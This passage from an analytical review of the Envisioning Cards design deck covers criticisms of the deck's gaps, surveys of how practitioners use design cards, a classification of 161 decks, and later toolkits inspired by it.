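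Designers liked the content of the first version but were put off by having to leave their usual software to use it, so Sinlapanuntakul and colleagues rebuilt the toolkit in FigJam, an online whiteboard that many designers already use. Designers may be reluctant to use a paper deck for the same reason. A classroom study would be unlikely to detect this reluctance, because students generally use whatever the teacher hands out.

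## Critical readings of the deck and surveys of design cards

Before Ballard wrote the eight cards for her class, she checked the 2011 and 2018 sets for gaps. She took the eight works behind her new cards, four on materials and four on time, and assessed how far the existing deck covered the central idea of each. She had helped make the deck and knew it unusually well, and Friedman supervised her dissertation. Her method would find gaps in almost any deck, because no set of short cards can hold the main ideas of eight works that its makers never set out to cover. A gap therefore matters only if it would make a team using the deck miss something important.

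### Time, endings and materials

Most of the cards about time look decades ahead. Ballard finds little in them about how people experience time now, or about the schedules they share. Her example is the academic quarter, which exists only because everyone at the university keeps to it. If a team used The Long Now to design an app that assigns warehouse shifts, they would think about workers decades from now, but the main harm may be that a worker does not learn until Sunday night when Monday's shift begins. A stakeholder card might still help the team notice this, but the time cards probably would not.

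Ballard also finds "no acknowledgment of endings" in the deck. The Long Now has designers picture a system still in use fifty years later, and Pause implies that design work will resume. Her wording is a little too strong, since Obsolescence deals with the end of support and Changing Hands with how owners let go of a product. She accepts that both cards come close, but argues that they deal with change and do not lead designers to plan the ending itself. For example, a company that makes hearing implants could use Obsolescence to work out which patients would suffer if software updates stopped, and still never decide who would then hold the code or pay to remove the device.

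The cards relevant to materials, Environmental Sustainability and Material Longevity, both concentrate on environmental impact. Ballard finds two things missing from them: people's physical experience of materials, and the economic reasons why devices have short lives, such as business models that depend on constant growth. A team could list every metal in a phone and switch to recycled ones while the company still planned to sell each customer a new phone every two years.

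Repair is perhaps the most surprising omission. The deck covers how materials age, but no card is about who mends a broken system. The Reimagining Infrastructure card even steers designers slightly towards new infrastructure and away from caring for what already exists. Ballard writes that she and her colleagues had long discussed the need for a repair card, but the second edition apparently doesn't add one.

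Teams can use the blank card to fill any of these gaps. This is an advantage of the format, but it only helps teams that have already noticed what is missing.

### Power and non-human stakeholders

Ballard finds that the stakeholder cards do not address the power some groups have over others. She extends the criticism to value sensitive design as a whole, which she says has not historically engaged in critiques of capitalism or racism, citing Friedman and Hendry's own textbook. The card closest to refusal, Choosing Not to Use, leaves out the pressure to be productive that can make abstaining difficult.

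A list of stakeholders can hide differences in power. A team designing a food delivery app might list customers, couriers, restaurants and the company side by side, although the company can cut couriers' pay overnight and no courier can do anything comparable to the company. *A Toolkit for Compliance, a Toolkit for Justice* (2025), a paper on tools for complying with the EU's AI Act, reports related recommendations from earlier studies of AI ethics toolkits. Researchers recommended that future toolkits replace box-ticking with participatory methods that are sensitive to power, and treat ethics as a matter of business decisions as well as design.

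The charge of box-ticking hardly fits the Envisioning Cards, because their prompts are open-ended. The makers could also point to the Political Realities card and to their advice elsewhere on protecting less powerful participants. But a team with only the deck will not see that advice, and none of the changes the makers list for the second edition concerns power.

The criticism about non-human stakeholders has received a better answer. The wording of the cards that Ballard read already allowed for them, and the second edition's wider examples and MOVA's lesson plan now include them explicitly. It is still unclear how a team should find out what such a stakeholder needs. Designers of ship-routing software cannot interview a humpback whale, so somebody has to speak for it, and a marine biologist, a fishing cooperative and a campaign group might describe its interests differently.

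### Large projects and design decisions

Other critics accept the deck's themes but doubt how much a team can do with it. The catalogue of responsible AI practices, for example, warns that the cards are hard to scale to many participants or to complex systems, but gives no study or explanation to support this. A large group seems manageable, since it can split up and anyone can print more decks, although someone then has to reconcile the smaller groups' answers.

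Complexity is harder to deal with. Suppose a hospital's triage system has twelve components from different suppliers, and a team works through five cards for each. At the 3 to 15 minutes that Umbrello and Yoo give for one activity, these sixty activities would take between 3 and 15 hours. The team could still miss a harm that arises only when two components interact. Applying the five cards once to the whole system would be much quicker, but the answers might be too general for the people responsible for each component.

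Colombo, Zhu and Pietrzykowski (2026) argue in *Tech Footprint Toolkit* that tools such as the Envisioning Cards help teams imagine future effects but give no structured guidance for judging a design against particular values or finding remedies. Their toolkit is meant to provide both. Designers first look at examples of harm in eight areas of human experience, such as the body, the mind and relationships. They then rate statements about their own system on a five-point scale, for instance that it prevents bodily fatigue, strain or discomfort. A radar chart shows the average score for each area, and the designers look for ways to improve the weak ones.

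The weight of this criticism depends on the deck's purpose. The makers' original statement, reproduced on the blog page *Envisioning Cards*, describes a modest aim, "to evoke consideration and discussion" of long-term and indirect effects, which doesn't require a way of judging designs. The aim on the deck's current site, *Envisioning Cards*, is more ambitious: people are invited to use the cards to "create ethical technology". Friedman and colleagues also include evaluation among the deck's uses. A team with either goal must eventually decide whether its design is good enough, and the cards provide no standard for deciding. The complaint about remedies is less convincing, because every card has a prompt for a concrete action, and the one on Environmental Sustainability extends to improving the environment.

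Structured guidance has its own problems. In a focus group on the Tech Footprint Toolkit, one of four academics had expected the toolkit to determine a system's likely impact, then realised that users have to estimate it themselves. Colombo and colleagues now stress that the toolkit is an aid to conversation. They warn that people could treat it as a checklist or use it to make a product look ethical without improving it (ethics-washing). They also plan to explore alternatives to numerical scores.

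Sinlapanuntakul and colleagues dropped scores from their AI toolkit. The first version's cards had a seven-point slider, and 21 of the 30 designers surveyed questioned how meaningful the numbers were. One asked how a 5 on trust differed from a 6. If designers cannot tell, adding scores to the Envisioning Cards would give teams a false sense of precision. Value dams and flows, the method that removes options that stakeholders strongly object to, looks like a better complement to the deck because the people affected make the judgements.

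### How many designers use design cards

In *What is in the Cards* (2023), Hsieh, Halperin and colleagues surveyed 103 design practitioners, 93% of them based in Taiwan, about design cards of any kind. Only 18 had used such cards in practice. Another 44 knew of them but had not used them, and the remaining 41 had never heard of them.

Even the users had mostly encountered the cards outside their everyday work. Workshops made up 52.2% of the settings they reported, the workplace 30.4% and education 17.4%. These percentages correspond to 12, 7 and 4 answers, so only about seven of the 103 respondents seem to have used design cards in the workplace.

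When the researchers asked participants to name specific decks, participants named only two, the IDEO Method Cards and the Bootleg Method Cards. Hsieh and colleagues themselves list the Envisioning Cards among the prominent examples of design cards, so a deck can be prominent in research without coming to practitioners' minds. But recalling a name is harder than recognising one, and a designer who once used the Envisioning Cards in somebody else's workshop might easily have forgotten their name.

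The 44 people who knew of design cards but had not used them gave three kinds of reason:

- *Content*: most said that the cards did not match the requirements of their work or offer practical value, and 18% of the responses mentioned uncertainty about how to apply them.
- *Cost*: 21% of the responses mentioned the time or money needed to find, obtain, learn and use a deck.
- *Workplace norms*: in 9.1% of the responses, the company or team had no established practice of using cards.

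The Envisioning Cards are available as a free PDF and their activities are short, but this doesn't help a designer whose manager sees no reason to use the cards.

An Open University page on card-based design tools reports that designers generally seem to like them, and that negative feedback is mainly about the difficulty of understanding how some decks work. Hsieh and colleagues recommend clear guidelines and concrete examples. *Design card sets*, which combines a literature survey with interviews of design students, instead points towards more abstract and evocative cards that people can apply flexibly. The findings may differ because of whom the researchers asked. The students gave first impressions of cards, whereas Hsieh and colleagues' practitioners explained why they had not used them in their jobs. A deck could serve both groups by keeping its prompts open and adding a worked example.

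The survey is reasonable evidence that design cards were uncommon in one active design community. If the 103 participants were a random sample, the true share of users in that community would probably lie between 11% and 26%. But they were volunteers from three online communities, so the survey's figure could be too high or too low. Members of such communities probably hear about new tools more often than other designers do, but 54% of the participants had two years of experience or less, which left little time to try many tools. Hsieh and colleagues say that the low use matches what they have seen outside Taiwan, but that is an informal impression. The survey is weaker evidence about the Envisioning Cards, because the researchers report no question about that deck.

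Newer figures are scarce. *From Paper to Card* (2024), a study of design cards generated with AI, recruited 21 designers through online communities at a university, 10 of whom had heard of design cards. In the Taiwanese survey, 62 out of 103 had. Neither sample is representative enough to show a trend, and the newer study measured only awareness. There appears to be no later survey of actual use.

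Designers' approval of a toolkit is also a poor guide to whether they will use it. Sinlapanuntakul and colleagues surveyed 30 designers about a toolkit the researchers had developed. On average, the designers rated its usefulness at 6.47 out of 7, but their own likelihood of adopting it at 5.57. They had so far only watched videos of it, so even the lower figure may be optimistic.

### What 161 decks contain

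In 2013, Wölfel and Merritt reviewed 18 card-based tools in *Method Card Design Dimensions*. In 2023, Hsieh and colleagues classified 161 decks dating from 1952 to 2020. They developed the categories with four experienced practitioners on a subset of 42 decks, then refined the scheme and coded the rest. A deck could belong to several categories.

| Type of knowledge | What the cards offer | Decks | Share |
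|---|---|---|---|
| Materials and domains | Knowledge about a technology, material or field | 74 | 46% |
| Values in practice | Support for considering values during design | 60 | 37% |
| Methods and tooling | Instructions for design methods | 33 | 20% |
| Creative inspiration | Images or provocations to spark ideas | 32 | 20% |
| Human insights | Findings about behaviour and psychology | 31 | 19% |
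| Problem definition | Information for framing a problem | 20 | 12% |
| Team building | Help with working together | 14 | 9% |

Hsieh and colleagues use the Envisioning Cards as their example of the "values in practice" category. Every deck in that category also belongs to at least one other, so they suspect that it captures a reflective way of thinking more than a type of knowledge. This fits the Envisioning Cards well, since a designer who draws Indirect Stakeholders learns few new facts but has to think about the product differently. Half of the decks from 2016 to 2020 are in this category, so a team looking for cards about values now has many alternatives to the 2011 deck.

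Hsieh and colleagues also recorded which stage of design each deck supports. They found that 81% suit generating ideas, 14% suit evaluation, and only three decks help with implementation, the work of turning a prototype into a finished product. The lack of guidance that Colombo and colleagues criticise is therefore typical of design cards. Hsieh and colleagues coded the decks from their contents and descriptions and had not used them all, so their classification cannot show which decks work best. Their remark that values decks offer greater depth than cards for more superficial exploration has the same limitation.

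### Later tools

The deck's influence is clearer among researchers who build new tools. *Value Cards* names the Envisioning Cards as an inspiration for a toolkit that teaches computer science students about the social effects of machine learning. In the version the researchers tested, students discuss which of eight models a court should use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. Model Cards show each model's accuracy and error rates. Persona Cards describe the interests of a judge, a defendant, a community member or a fairness advocate, and Checklist Cards list points to consider.

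The researchers tried the toolkit in a class at Carnegie Mellon University and analysed results from 56 students in 14 groups. Every group had the Model Cards, but the researchers varied the other two types. Average scores on a quiz about the technical concepts rose from 0.68 before the activity to 0.84 a week after it. Since no group went without cards, other coursework or the discussion could explain some of the improvement.

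Students who had the Checklist Cards but no Persona Cards rated their understanding of other people's perspectives at 5.0 out of 7, compared with 5.8 for students who had only the Model Cards and 6.3 for those who had all three types. The researchers suggest that the checklist took time away from talking about stakeholders. Some students also said that having a role from the Persona Cards made them defensive. Each version was used by only three or four groups, so one unusual group could shift an average considerably. Still, the result raises the possibility that an additional card can make a discussion worse.

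The researchers had written the four personas themselves and worried that this oversimplified people's values. They proposed borrowing the "create your own" card from the Envisioning Cards, so that participants write the personas.

The AI toolkit by Sinlapanuntakul and colleagues stays closer to the original Envisioning Cards, which they call the existing resource most similar to their own. They consider the cards strong for early ethical reflection, but say the deck does not address the capabilities of AI or support continued reflection over time. They also describe tensions between values as only implicit in the deck, which overlooks the Value Tensions card.

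In the toolkit, designers put two cards on the axes of a map and place product ideas between them. One of the 12 designers in the interview study had planned a neighbourhood feed personalised for each resident. While using the map, the designer began to wonder whether people who see different versions of their neighbourhood are really living together, and added a shared feed.

Designers who found the cards about harms in the first ten minutes made an average of 3.26 changes to their core idea, compared with 1.84 for those who found them later. The researchers use this as part of their evidence that encountering harms early matters. However, the designers moved through the toolkit freely during a task of about 45 minutes, so those who found the cards early also had longer to revise. The averages are also puzzling, because whole-number counts from twelve or fewer people cannot produce either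 figure. In a fairer test, designers would receive the cards at set times and all have equally long to revise afterwards.
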